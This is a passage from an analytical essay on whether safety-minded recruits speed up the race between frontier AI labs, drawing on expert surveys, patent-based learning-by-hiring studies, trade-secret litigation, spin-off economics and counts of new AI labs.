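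Two of the replies describe opposite effects on the number of competitors, neither of which a headcount captures. Expert 5, who thought there was no plan for surviving AGI, told people not to show off exciting capabilities or make AI companies look so profitable that everyone else wants to start one. Expert 4 said one benefit of faster progress was that fewer organisations would be building AGI when it mattered most.

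Eleven anonymous answers are limited evidence. Readers don't know which experts worked at a lab or had a financial stake in one, and Remmelt Ellen told 80,000 Hours at the time to think twice about advice from researchers paid by technology companies.

The 2021 headcount is also a poor guide now. It covers a general machine-learning conference, where many authors work on things that have little to do with frontier models, and it predates ChatGPT and the hiring that followed. A larger field makes each person's share of it smaller, but in a race between labs the relevant share is of the few teams that train the leading models, and those teams are far smaller.

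Recruits' contributions have probably also become less equal. Some frontier-lab teams told MATS that AI had completely changed how they worked within three years, and teams were moving towards AI agents that build whole features on their own. Experienced engineers got much more out of these tools because they could see when the code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted the code uncritically. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. If they are right, a junior recruit adds less to a lab's speed than in 2021 and a senior one adds more.

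### Who sped up GPT-3

The best-known argument for a large effect is Ellen's September 2025 claim that Dario Amodei and a few safety-minded colleagues at OpenAI removed most of the obstacles to a product like ChatGPT, and so set off the boom that followed. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT.

Ellen's account leans heavily on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. It begins in 2017, when Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. The method later helped turn language models into commercial products. In January 2020, a group that included Amodei and three other future founders of Anthropic published a study of how language models improve as their data, computing power and size increase. Over about three years, by Ellen's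 figures, these researchers increased the data by a factor of 100, the size of the models by 1,000 and the computing power by 10,000. OpenAI then published a paper on GPT-3 and offered commercial access to the model, which got the attention of researchers at other labs.

He doesn't think anyone else was about to do this. Google had invented the transformer, the design these models use, but its head of AI research, Jeff Dean, couldn't persuade executives to invest much more in language models even after GPT-3. They changed course only after ChatGPT. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI paid for much of the computing power behind GPT-3, and Ellen also doubts that Microsoft would have made it if the lab had not scaled up so fast. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

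That guess is about OpenAI as a whole, though, and the counterfactual test is about the safety-minded people in it. If they had refused to do the scaling, OpenAI might have found others to do it. Ellen says it is unclear whether the company would have managed it without them, and thinks it might have given up on the idea.

The usual reply is that another company would soon have done the same thing, and Ellen says Amodei's team believed this. Some of Ellen's evidence supports that belief. Dean wanted to spend more at Google, and outsiders could follow OpenAI's published methods to train their own versions. But Dean made his case after GPT-3 existed, and the outsiders were using OpenAI's methods, so we can't infer from either what would have happened if OpenAI had not gone first. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied to Ellen that many of his factual claims were wrong and that Hao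 was not a reliable source on the company, but did not go through the claims in detail.

"Soon" also covers a wide range of times. Even if the group brought the boom forward by only six months, its effect was still about a thousand times that of the junior engineer in the example.

Another reply is that if worried people stay away, people who worry less will do the work. Ellen accepts that this would happen and prefers it. He argues that if people openly indifferent to the danger had scaled up GPT, the safety community would at least have been clear about its position, instead of wondering whether to support friends who were building the thing it feared. He has also written that he would rather see less talented people join the labs. GPT-3 is an awkward case for the reply because worried people were in charge and scaled the models anyway. One reason was that they hoped to get ahead and then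 take time to make the models safe before release, but OpenAI commercialised GPT-3 quickly, which Ellen says Amodei had not intended.

The story's relevance to career advice depends on how rare such people are. Amodei's circle directed a lab's research and had a large share of its computing power to use. Few readers of career guides will ever be in that position. But if one recruit in a thousand brought dangerous AI forward by a year and the other 999 changed nothing, the average would be about nine hours per recruit, roughly twice the junior engineer's effect. All of that would come from one person, so a survey of typical recruits would miss it.

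### Joe Rogero's case against joining at all

Joe Rogero's advice to every engineer who asks is to stay away from frontier labs, including their safety teams. He objects that the argument "better me than the alternative" assumes that you won't do the job better than the next engineer, that you will improve safety, and that there is no better way to help outside the lab, such as through policy.

He grants that the first may well be true, though he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his being mediocre at his job. He is much more doubtful about the second because, he argues, labs turn safety work into better products. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Engineers can even use a test for dangerous capabilities as a target for improving the model. He also thinks people give up on policy too easily, since many policymakers are privately worried and most Americans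 support regulating AI.

Rogero also rejects the idea of joining a lab to learn, which Experts 1 and 4 recommended with conditions. He says the hiring bar is now so high that anyone a frontier lab hires for machine-learning research could probably already do good research elsewhere, and that labs offer few chances for direct mentoring. Kidd's description of the labs fits the point about mentoring. He told The Cognitive Revolution that managers at OpenAI may have 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that he believed one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18.

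Rogero concedes that recruits may be replaceable, so his argument is mostly about what they give up by not working somewhere better. That could be a good reason to turn down a lab job even if taking it wouldn't affect the race. He also writes that the most reckless driver sets the pace. If so, an extra engineer at a more careful lab can't slow the race down, but may not speed it up much either.

### Where safety-minded people work

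Training programmes give some idea of how many people follow this path. MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme. It reports that 80 percent of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10 percent have co-founded safety start-ups that are still active. The 80 percent figure combines people on lab safety teams with those at other employers.

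A hand count of about 650 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, addresses critics' concern more directly. It found about 30 people, or 4.5 percent, working at frontier labs outside the teams that work explicitly on safety. The count relied partly on AI tools and quick judgements about people's roles, and its compiler called the results directional. An earlier MATS alumni report, from 2024, listed three people doing capabilities work, two of them at Anthropic.

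Even 30 people can make a difference, depending on whether others would have filled their jobs. If all 30 joined the invented lab from earlier as junior engineers, and each replaced someone nearly as good, the lab would arrive about five days sooner. If each took a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, it would arrive about twelve weeks sooner.

The programmes may move labs from one case towards the other. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, they most often mentioned better skills, a stronger résumé and professional connections as benefits, all of which help people clear a hiring bar. The 123 respondents chose to take part and, according to the analysis, were probably more successful than other alumni, so their answers can't be used to estimate what share of alumni end up at labs.

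Most of those who do go to labs seem to want to join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, the top three choices in one MATS cohort's career survey. Anthropic may be taking a growing share. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year. None of the leading labs appears to publish how many of its staff work on safety, so it is hard to tell whether safety teams are growing faster than the labs as a whole.

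Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, discussed the worry that Anthropic already takes too much of the safety community's talent. He called it a real concern, partly because some of those people might be more useful elsewhere. He joined anyway because he thought his particular job, helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, was notably better there. If talent is concentrating at Anthropic, recruits are spreading across rival labs less evenly than Cale feared, and their effect on the lead depends largely on whether Anthropic is ahead or behind.

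Carlsmith also separates the question of whether a company does good from whether one more person working there does. He believes Anthropic is good for the world on balance, though he is less confident than he would like. He says that belief doesn't decide the matter for him, since he knows people doing useful safety work at companies he trusts much less.

### What 80,000 Hours advises now

In September 2026, 80,000 Hours' recommendation on working at a leading AI lab was still "it's complicated", in a text that had changed little since August 2024. The first version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* (June 2023), said that many roles had high potential to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The current summary is somewhat more guarded and says "some roles".

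*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* favours roles in safety research, governance, the design of company safety policies, and information security, including protecting models from theft. It advises readers to avoid the vast majority of other jobs at these companies, from research on more powerful models to sales and human resources, unless they have great confidence in the company's leadership. Within capabilities work, it describes training ever larger models as probably the biggest accelerator, and treats later fine-tuning and product work as less of a concern. It also suggests looking at government institutes, non-profit research groups and universities, which offer many more openings than they used to.

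80,000 Hours quotes Expert 8's arithmetic in a footnote but worries that people can use this kind of reasoning to justify unethical work, though it doesn't say the reasoning is always wrong. It generally gives replaceability little weight because the effect is usually too hard to model. It adds that if you believe a job is harmful, there is a strong common-sense moral case for not doing it yourself, even if someone else will.

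A recruit who chooses a risk-reducing role may not stay in it. The charity has heard of companies encouraging applicants for such roles to try out for other positions during the hiring process, and it tells readers to watch for the same thing after they join. It is also unsure whether a recruit who speeds up one company's progress would speed up other companies too. That might happen if the others had more reason to race or learned from leaks and published insights, but it might not, because the companies compete for the same computing power, talent and investment.

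## What know-how moves when staff change employer

A recruit who speeds up one lab may also speed up its rivals, most directly by going to work for one of them. How much this helps the rival depends on how much the recruit knows that the rival couldn't have found out some other way.

### What a recruit can carry

A recruit brings, among other things, tacit knowledge of what works. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) describes this knowledge as rules of thumb about building models and experience of where they go wrong, which engineers pick up by running experiments.

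Recruits can also save a lab time by knowing what failed. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has 20 candidate methods for one step in training, only one of them works, and each takes a week to test. Testing them in random order, the lab would need ten and a half weeks on average to find the one that works. It would need only one week if it hired someone who had seen the right method in use at a rival. If the recruit had never seen that method but remembered ten that the rival tried and dropped, the lab would need five and a half weeks on average.

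If published papers had already ruled out those ten, the lab would have needed only five and a half weeks without a recruit. A recruit who knows the answer would then save four and a half weeks instead of nine and a half, and one who remembers only the failures would save nothing.

Besides recruits and papers, competitors can learn from released products and leaks. A released product shows every competitor that something is possible, and people outside the lab can study how it behaves. If a method would have become public in six months, a recruit who brings it today gives the new employer at most a six-month head start. A lab with plenty of computing power can also test several methods at once, which makes what the recruit remembers less valuable. So hiring should matter most when labs publish little and experiments are expensive.

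A recruit may also bring former colleagues along. If each of them knows part of a method, the new employer gains more of that method as well as more staff.

### Engineers and their patents

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote that people who move between firms spread information, and that property rights could only partly prevent it. Later researchers tested the idea with patents. A patent names its inventor, usually names the firm that owns it, and cites earlier patents. If an engineer is named on patents at one firm and then another, the engineer has probably changed jobs. If the new firm then cites the engineer's old patents more often, it is probably making more use of the ideas in them. This is usually called learning by hiring.

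Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to move with them when the new firm was less tied to its past work, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology. A newer or more distant company fits these conditions better than a frontier lab that trains similar models, so a lab's former staff may do more for an outsider than for the lab's closest rival.

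Such studies are hard to interpret because firms don't hire at random. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of IBM's inventors, found that the quality of their work helped predict who moved. A good inventor's patents would have attracted more citations from everybody, including the new employer, even if the inventor had stayed.

*Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) tried to remove this bias. It took 3,976 patents from the 1980s, each by a single inventor who later changed firms, and paired each with a patent from the same year and field whose inventor didn't move. It then counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent over 12 years. Even before the move, hiring firms cited their future recruits' patents more than the paired ones, so comparing citations only after the move would have exaggerated the effect. The study therefore compared how much the citation rates changed after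 the move.

After a firm hired an inventor, its citations of the inventor's earlier patents rose from about 14 to about 40 a year per 1,000 patents. Adjusted for changes in how often the firm cited similar patents, the increase was about 202 percent. The journal version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), reports 219 percent. Anyone could read these patents, but firms used them about three times as much after hiring the inventor. The spread of unpublished know-how probably depends even more on hiring.

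Almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier work. Only a third came from inventors other than the recruits and their collaborators. Singh and Agrawal expected the recruits' share to fall as colleagues learned, but it stayed high for years.

If frontier labs are similar, a rival that hires one researcher gets that researcher's methods, but its other staff don't learn them quickly. The rival might need to hire a whole team to catch up on something complicated, and it could lose much of the benefit if the team left.

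Singh and Agrawal don't claim to have proved cause and effect. A firm may hire an expert and start reading the expert's patents because it already plans to enter the field. Singh and Agrawal got very similar results when they matched the pairs more closely, using earlier citations and the inventors' careers. This reduces the problem, but only something close to random assignment of recruits to firms would remove it.

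Know-how can also flow back to the old employer. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, a study of semiconductor firms, found that companies that lost staff became more likely to cite the patents of the companies their former employees had joined. This is probably because former colleagues keep talking. A leading lab that loses a researcher to a rival may therefore learn something about that rival, which would offset part of the loss.

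Safety-minded staff may be more likely than others to have friends at rival labs, since many of them went through the same training programmes and share a cause. Trust between these friends might make the labs less hostile to each other, but it could also lead the friends to share technical details. These patent studies cover engineers and inventors in general, so they offer no direct evidence on whether safety-minded staff pass on more know-how than others.

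### Two studies of AI workers

Wang and colleagues traced AI workers from employer to employer, using about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 compiled by the data company Revelio Labs. They counted people as AI workers if their job titles or descriptions contained words from a list of AI skills. They found 2,189 listed companies that had hired some of these workers from nearly 16,000 other organisations.

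For each company, the paper measured the share of staff doing AI at the firms its AI workers were hired from, averaged across those hires. A company that hired three AI workers from a firm where 10 percent of staff do AI, and one from a firm where 2 percent do, would score 8 percent. The paper then tested whether companies with higher scores sold more than others with the same capital, materials and staff, including AI staff.

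Such companies sold slightly more. Wang and colleagues estimate the effect at around 0.5 percent, which in this kind of model normally means that a company whose sources were twice as AI-heavy sold about a third of one percent more. They consider this large for a group that made up only about 0.2 percent of the workforce. Earlier studies estimated 2 to 3 percent for ordinary IT staff, but there were roughly ten times as many of them.

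This design makes it hard to tell whether the recruits caused the extra sales. The main analysis compares companies within an industry, not each company with its own past, so a well-run company that sells more and also attracts people from AI-heavy firms would produce the same pattern even if no know-how moved. To address this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete clauses. Enforcement affects where a company can hire from, but presumably not how well it is run. The result pointed the same way, but was so much larger that they draw conclusions only about its direction.

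They also report that the benefit came mainly from recruits whose old employers were "flat", with few layers of management, or ran a lot of quick experiments. Many people would describe AI labs that way. But they measure flatness by dividing the number of employees by the number of management levels, with a maximum of twelve levels. A company with 100,000 staff and ten levels therefore counts as far flatter, with a score of 10,000, than a start-up with 100 staff and four levels, which scores 25. The finding may reflect hiring from big companies more than hiring from flat ones.

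In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of Revelio records to map moves among listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They scored each company on its hiring with PageRank, which gives more weight to recruits from companies that themselves score highly.

When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, its market value (including debt) was about 2.3 percent higher the following year, after allowing for its assets and the size of its workforce. This compares each company with itself over time, so the result can't come from some companies having always been better than others, but it could still come from companies that were improving for some other reason.

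Li and colleagues also matched each company whose rank had jumped suddenly with a similar company whose rank had not. The two groups had followed similar paths before the jump. Afterwards, the companies that had jumped were worth about 10 percent more than their matches, though with 136 such companies the plausible range runs from under 1 percent to about 21 percent. Their revenue also rose, but there was no clear rise in profits.

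These results fit the idea that recruits bring know-how, but Li and colleagues point out that the results could also arise because a company with improving prospects attracts both skilled people and investors. Market value doesn't measure know-how directly, and a company can become more valuable without building anything better.

Their data on where people went may be more useful for thinking about a race. The top tenth of companies by AI hiring received 56 percent of the AI workers who moved in 2010 and 73 percent in 2022. But talent can concentrate in a few companies without the same companies staying on top. In the United States, more than a quarter of the companies at the centre of the AI network dropped out of that group each year, compared with under a tenth in the network for other workers.

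Neither study provides much evidence about frontier labs. Wang and colleagues measure sales only at listed companies, and Li and colleagues exclude private companies altogether, so OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the results. Li and colleagues also treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one firm, so Google DeepMind is counted as part of Alphabet. Their data end in 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared. A bank hiring its first machine-learning team probably has far more to learn from its recruits than a frontier lab has from another lab's staff.

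### Moves between the leading labs

The effect of a move between frontier labs depends on its direction and on what the person knows. In the earlier three-lab example of the 2013 racing model, the leader has a capability of 0.8, the runner-up has 0.6, and the leader's safety level equals its lead. Suppose each researcher's ordinary work adds 0.02 to a lab's capability, and a researcher from the leader also knows methods that would add 0.05 to the runner-up's capability.

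If one researcher leaves the leader for the runner-up, the leader drops to 0.78 and the runner-up rises to 0.67. The lead falls to 0.11 and stays there until the leader finds a replacement. If a researcher moves from the runner-up to the leader but brings no knowledge that is new to the leader, the lead grows to 0.24.

If one researcher moves in each direction, their ordinary work cancels out, but the runner-up still gains the 0.05 and the lead falls to 0.15. So even an equal exchange of staff can narrow the gap, because the lab that is behind has more to learn. This is probably the best reason to think that job-hopping makes a race closer, whoever does it. This reason would be weaker if the runner-up also had useful methods that the leader lacked, which seems likely when labs have pursued different ideas.

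The argument changes when the know-how is about safety, because a researcher who takes a better way of testing or monitoring models to a rival helps it take precautions with less effort. Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic may have brought Anthropic some know-how of this kind. But if Joe Rogero is right that labs turn safety work into better products, some of that know-how will also increase capabilities.

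Pay gives a rough idea of how much companies value the people they recruit. Wang and colleagues cite reports that Meta offered leading AI researchers between $200 million and $500 million each in 2025. Offers that large suggest Meta expected more than an ordinary engineer's output, but they don't show whether it was paying for talent, for knowledge of how a rival trained its models, or for colleagues who might follow. Meta may also have wanted to take researchers away from a competitor.

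In October 2025, Meta laid off more than 600 people from its AI division. Wang and colleagues treat the layoffs as a sign that having top talent doesn't guarantee a company can use it. The layoffs are weak evidence, since a company can cut hundreds of jobs while its most expensive recruits do what it hoped. To know whether the hiring worked, you'd have to compare Meta's later models with the ones it would have built with the same computing power but without the recruits.

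### Trade-secret suits

Labs sometimes claim in court that a rival has taken their know-how. According to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers say companies are turning to such suits because competition for engineers is fierce and other intellectual property rights protect AI technology poorly.

In the best-known case between frontier labs, xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. According to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*, xAI said two employees took code before leaving, while they were in contact with an OpenAI recruiter, but it didn't say the recruiter had told them to do so.

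Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight former employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time. She allowed xAI to amend its complaint.

xAI tried again, and in June she dismissed the amended version without allowing another attempt. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a new recruit to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. This time the case turned largely on one engineer, Xuechen Li. As The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports, she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced him to take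 its secrets. In July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

The rulings leave open whether any know-how moved. Lin was deciding whether xAI had alleged enough against OpenAI itself for the case to proceed, and she didn't have to decide whether anything xAI knew had ended up in OpenAI's models. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, courts in the region want specific claims that the new employer used a secret, and won't infer use just because people took confidential files and then did similar jobs for a competitor.

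Even if the case had gone ahead, xAI would have struggled to prove that its trade secrets were used. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden calls this one of the thorniest questions in such cases. A borrowed training method is much harder to detect in a finished model than a stolen part is in a rival's machine. It is harder still if someone passed the method on in a meeting, for example by warning that some approach doesn't work at large scale.

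Suits like this may discourage departing staff from copying files, but they do much less to stop researchers from taking their general experience with them. They might still slow down job moves by making everyone involved nervous, which OpenAI accuses Apple of trying to do. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over consumer hardware, alleging that former Apple staff had helped OpenAI get Apple's secrets. OpenAI denies this and has countersued. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, OpenAI says that 400 people have moved to it from Apple so far and that Apple wants to intimidate others out of leaving. If the number is right, the threat of a lawsuit hasn't stopped large numbers of people from moving, though the dispute is about devices rather than training models.

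### What it would take to measure the effect on the gap

None of the studies above measures how a researcher's move changes the gap between two frontier labs. Researchers could measure this by adapting the design that Singh and Agrawal used for patents. They would record when senior people moved, measure the gap between the two labs' best models before and after, and compare the change with that in pairs of labs that exchanged nobody.

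But with only a few frontier labs, there would be few such pairs to compare. A new model also takes months to build and depends on computing power and many other people's work. If a lab hires five researchers and doubles its computing power in the same year, you can't tell from public test scores which of the two helped it catch up.

The hiring lab is in a better position to know what know-how a recruit brought. It could record which experiments it skipped because the recruit had already seen them fail, and estimate how long they would have taken. But that record would also give the recruit's former employer the evidence of use it would need in court, so labs have a good reason not to keep one.

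## How staff leave to found new labs

Researchers who leave a lab can start a rival instead of joining one. Economists call firms founded this way intra-industry spin-offs. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) summarises studies of such firms in cars, tyres, lasers, computer chips and other industries. In many innovative industries, more than a fifth of entrants are spin-offs, and they consistently do better than other start-ups.

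### Why employees found rivals

Economists have offered several explanations for why employees leave to start their own firms. An employee may make a discovery and keep quiet about it because the employer can't credibly promise a fair reward. Or the employer may know about the idea but not want it, perhaps because it would reduce sales of an existing product. Some employees may learn how to make money in the industry and decide to do it for themselves.

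Klepper and Thompson think these explanations miss what happened in many of the best-known cases, where leading people in a firm disagreed about technology or management and those who lost the argument left. Their 2005 review, *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries*, had already stressed such disagreements, and the 2009 paper turns the idea into a model.

In the model, a firm is worth A − (θ − x)², where x is its strategy, θ is the best strategy, which nobody knows, and A is the firm's value if the two match. Doubling the error therefore quadruples the loss. Several managers collect evidence about θ, share it and update their estimates. The firm then follows an average of those estimates, weighted by each manager's influence. If a manager's estimate differs from the firm's strategy by Δ, that manager expects the firm to lose Δ² by not following the estimate. The manager leaves to found a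 company once Δ² reaches k, the cost of founding one.

Sensible managers who share all their evidence should end up with the same view. To explain why managers still disagree, Klepper and Thompson assume that one has better information than the rest and that the others can't tell.

In this example with invented numbers, a lab's research strategy is on a scale from 0 (staying entirely with its current method) to 10 (switching entirely to a new one). Five managers each run a test. Four of the tests point to 0, and the fifth manager's test points to 10. The other four managers treat all the tests as equally reliable and settle on the average, 2. The fifth knows that her test was four times as precise as each of the others, so she gives it four times the weight and settles on 5. If all five have an equal say, the lab chooses 2.6. She expects the lab to lose about 5.8 units of value as a result,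 which is the square of the 2.4-point gap between its choice and hers. Starting a company would mean losing 8 units, so she stays.

Then a new chief executive arrives and stops listening to her. The lab moves to 2, the loss she expects from staying rises to 9, and she leaves. She would also have left under the old management if eager investors had cut the cost of founding from 8 to 5. But if the lab had given her half the say, it would have chosen 3.5, and her expected loss from staying would have been about 2.3.

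The example leaves out the beliefs managers start with. In the full model they all begin with the same guess, so managers at a young firm have little to disagree about. Disagreements grow as evidence comes in, then fade once the accumulated evidence has led everyone to more or less the right strategy. The chance of a spin-off therefore rises at first and later falls.

The same arithmetic applies to disagreements about how careful to be. A safety-minded recruit who starts out further from the employer's strategy than an ordinary engineer is more likely to reach the point of leaving, unless the lab gives such people real influence. This is the best theoretical reason I know of to think that safety-minded staff in particular might produce extra labs. It is incomplete because the manager in the model can only stay or found a company, while a real dissenter can also go to a university, a government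 institute or a charity. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, plans to work for a non-profit, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

The model is also not evidence that founders are usually right. Klepper and Thompson admit that the success of spin-offs is "virtually built into the model", because they assume the dissenter has better information. In other versions, everyone is overconfident, and people leave over ideas that are no better than their employer's.

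### What happened in chips, lasers and disk drives

Silicon Valley's chip industry has the most famous spin-offs. In 1957 eight employees left the transistor company Shockley, partly because of a disagreement about which technology to pursue, and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Fairchild helped invent the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one chip, and became a leader of the industry. It also produced 24 spin-offs, including Amelco and Signetics, which were founded in 1961 after Fairchild's head of research, Gordon Moore, failed to see the full potential of integrated circuits. Moore left in 1968, frustrated that Fairchild couldn't turn its new products into sales, and founded Intel with Robert Noyce. Intel then produced six spin-offs. Fairchild went into a long decline and by 1987 was no longer an independent chip maker.

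The laser industry had similar quarrels on a smaller scale. Spectra-Physics considered miniaturising the laser it sold for scanners but decided against it. A research manager who thought this was a mistake left with an engineer and a marketing manager from another firm to found Uniphase in 1981, and their work led to the hand-held scanner.

Better firms produce more spin-offs in cars, tyres, chips, disk drives and lasers. In the disk-drive studies, firms with better technology and firms that had entered the market earlier produced more spin-offs than others of similar size, so the pattern isn't just because better firms are bigger and have more people who could leave. These firms' spin-offs also had better technology, although one study found that this didn't help them survive longer.

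If AI labs resemble disk-drive makers, a lab that succeeds will produce more rivals than one that doesn't, and probably stronger ones. That would be a problem for the plan to put safety-minded people into one careful lab so that it gets far ahead.

Spin-offs also become more common around the time when another company buys the firm, especially one from a different industry, and after the firm hires a chief executive from outside. In several industries, the rate rises until the firm is about 14 years old, then falls. OpenAI, founded in 2015, would be approaching the peak. But in the model, the rate falls only if the best strategy stays the same long enough for people to agree on it. In AI the best strategy keeps changing, so people may continue to disagree.

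Some people leave because their employer changes course. Thompson and Chen (2011) point out in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology* that many spin-offs carried on with old ideas their parent companies were abandoning. A lab that moves its people from open-ended research to products could lose researchers this way.

The stories about disagreement may not be fully reliable. Klepper and Thompson took them from historical accounts and from what the founders said, and a founder may prefer to remember leaving over a principle rather than over pay. Money was a factor in some cases. National Semiconductor's founder left Fairchild partly over meagre stock options, and the laser company Questek grew out of a quarrel over how to divide the proceeds of a sale. The cases are also mostly spin-offs that did well, and we know much less about people who left after a disagreement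 and failed.

### Non-compete clauses

Employers can try to stop staff from founding competitors by using non-compete clauses, but how well this works depends on where the employer is. In California, a law from 1872 voids these clauses and almost any other contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession. Since 2024, the state has treated non-compete clauses as void even if the employee signed them elsewhere. A researcher at a San Francisco lab can resign and start a competitor the next day, as long as they take no trade secrets.

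British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate interest of the employer and goes no further than is reasonable. A British employer can also keep a departing employee on full pay but away from work until the notice period ends, which is known as garden leave. London-based Google DeepMind has reportedly used paid restrictions of up to a year for some staff. In late 2025 the British government asked for views on reforms to non-compete clauses, ranging from a time limit to a ban.

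The best-known natural experiment comes from Michigan, which repealed an old law against non-compete clauses in 1985. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patents to follow inventors before and after the repeal, and compared Michigan with states that still refused to enforce the clauses. Inventors in Michigan became less likely to change employer, and the effect was stronger for narrow specialists. The repeal was part of a wider reform of competition law and was apparently unintended, so it is unlikely that lawmakers were responding to something else that was already making inventors change jobs less often.

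That experiment is about changing jobs, but other studies have looked at new firms. Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson found that extra venture capital led to more start-ups in American regions where the law didn't enforce non-competes than in regions where it did. Evan Starr and two colleagues found that stricter enforcement was associated with fewer spin-offs in the same industry, but that those that formed started larger and lasted longer.

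Non-compete clauses probably put off weaker founders more than strong ones. A famous researcher whom investors are eager to give a billion dollars can wait a year. But some of the founder's know-how would go stale during the wait, and in a field that moves as fast as AI, this may matter more than whether the new lab appears at all. Restrictions also don't make people want to stay. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent, new data shows* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company as once the leading destination for many elite researchers, especially in Europe.

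Most of the American labs are in California, where employers have never been able to enforce noncompete agreements. Keeping safety-minded people out of these labs wouldn't change how easily other staff can leave.

### Counting the new labs

Counts of neolabs vary widely by source. The Economist found 29 founded over two years, which had raised a combined $23 billion, according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). Less than 35 percent had released anything commercial. Only slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

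Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 labs and $40 billion over three years. Leonis Capital, a Silicon Valley investor, gives the largest figures, with 119 neolabs and $94.3 billion since 2024. *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Sina Tech (新浪科技), reproduces the Leonis analysis. Leonis includes companies working on robots, AI for science and models of the physical world. Radical's shorter list is more useful for thinking about a race, since a robotics company may never compete with OpenAI. Radical and Leonis are both investors with an interest in the category looking important, and Radical has put money into at least one of the labs.

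A neolab doesn't have to be a spin-off either. Ben Spector was a doctoral student at Stanford when he started Flapping Airplanes, which aims to train models with much less data and computing power. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports that he had no conventional pitch and no idea for a product, but investors were eager to invest anyway. The company raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion later, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*.

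However, several neolabs come from the frontier labs, and Thinking Machines Lab is one of the best known. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 and raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before it had released a product. She says she wants AI that extends human will and judgement. Its first product, Tinker, helps researchers and developers adapt existing models, and the company has since released its own large model, Inkling.

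Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026, after 27 years, to start Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, all senior people at Google. They want to automate research by having AI agents propose hypotheses, run experiments and use the results to plan the next ones, starting with machine learning and later moving on to medicine, materials and energy. UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion* reports that the company has 43 staff and has run more than 5,000 automated cycles of improvement on its models and infrastructure. According to Inc. Russia, it hasn't disclosed a product or a business model, and there is no evidence that its system can develop more powerful generations of AI entirely on its own.

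Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in Discovery Loop, so the founders seem to have left their employer on much better terms than Fairchild's founders did. Such an investment gives the old employer a share of the profits if the departing staff turn out to be right, which might make it less keen to stop them.

Mirendil, another young lab, raised $200 million in June 2026 to build autonomous AI systems. Other founders have left to work on projects far from the frontier. William Fedus, a former OpenAI researcher, leads Periodic Labs, which applies AI to science. Miles Wang left OpenAI for a still-unnamed drug-discovery start-up. Dina (2026) reports in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* that he was in talks to raise $200 million at a $2 billion valuation.

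Disagreement about technology seems to explain part of the wave. Mint reports that a large group of leading researchers believe models like ChatGPT and Claude have hit a dead end and will never match human intelligence. The top companies dispute this. A researcher who shares the group's view and works at a company built on such models is in much the same position as the fifth manager in the example.

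Investors have meanwhile made it much easier for people like that to found a lab. Leonis compares pricing a neolab to auctioning researchers who have left big companies, with the price depending on who the founders are and who else will join them. According to TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026), these founders attract investors partly because they have seen what works at scale. In the model's terms, the cost k has fallen sharply for a small group of people, so more of them will leave even if they are no unhappier than before.

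None of these counts records why the founders left, so they can't show how many were safety-minded.

### How many became competitors at the frontier

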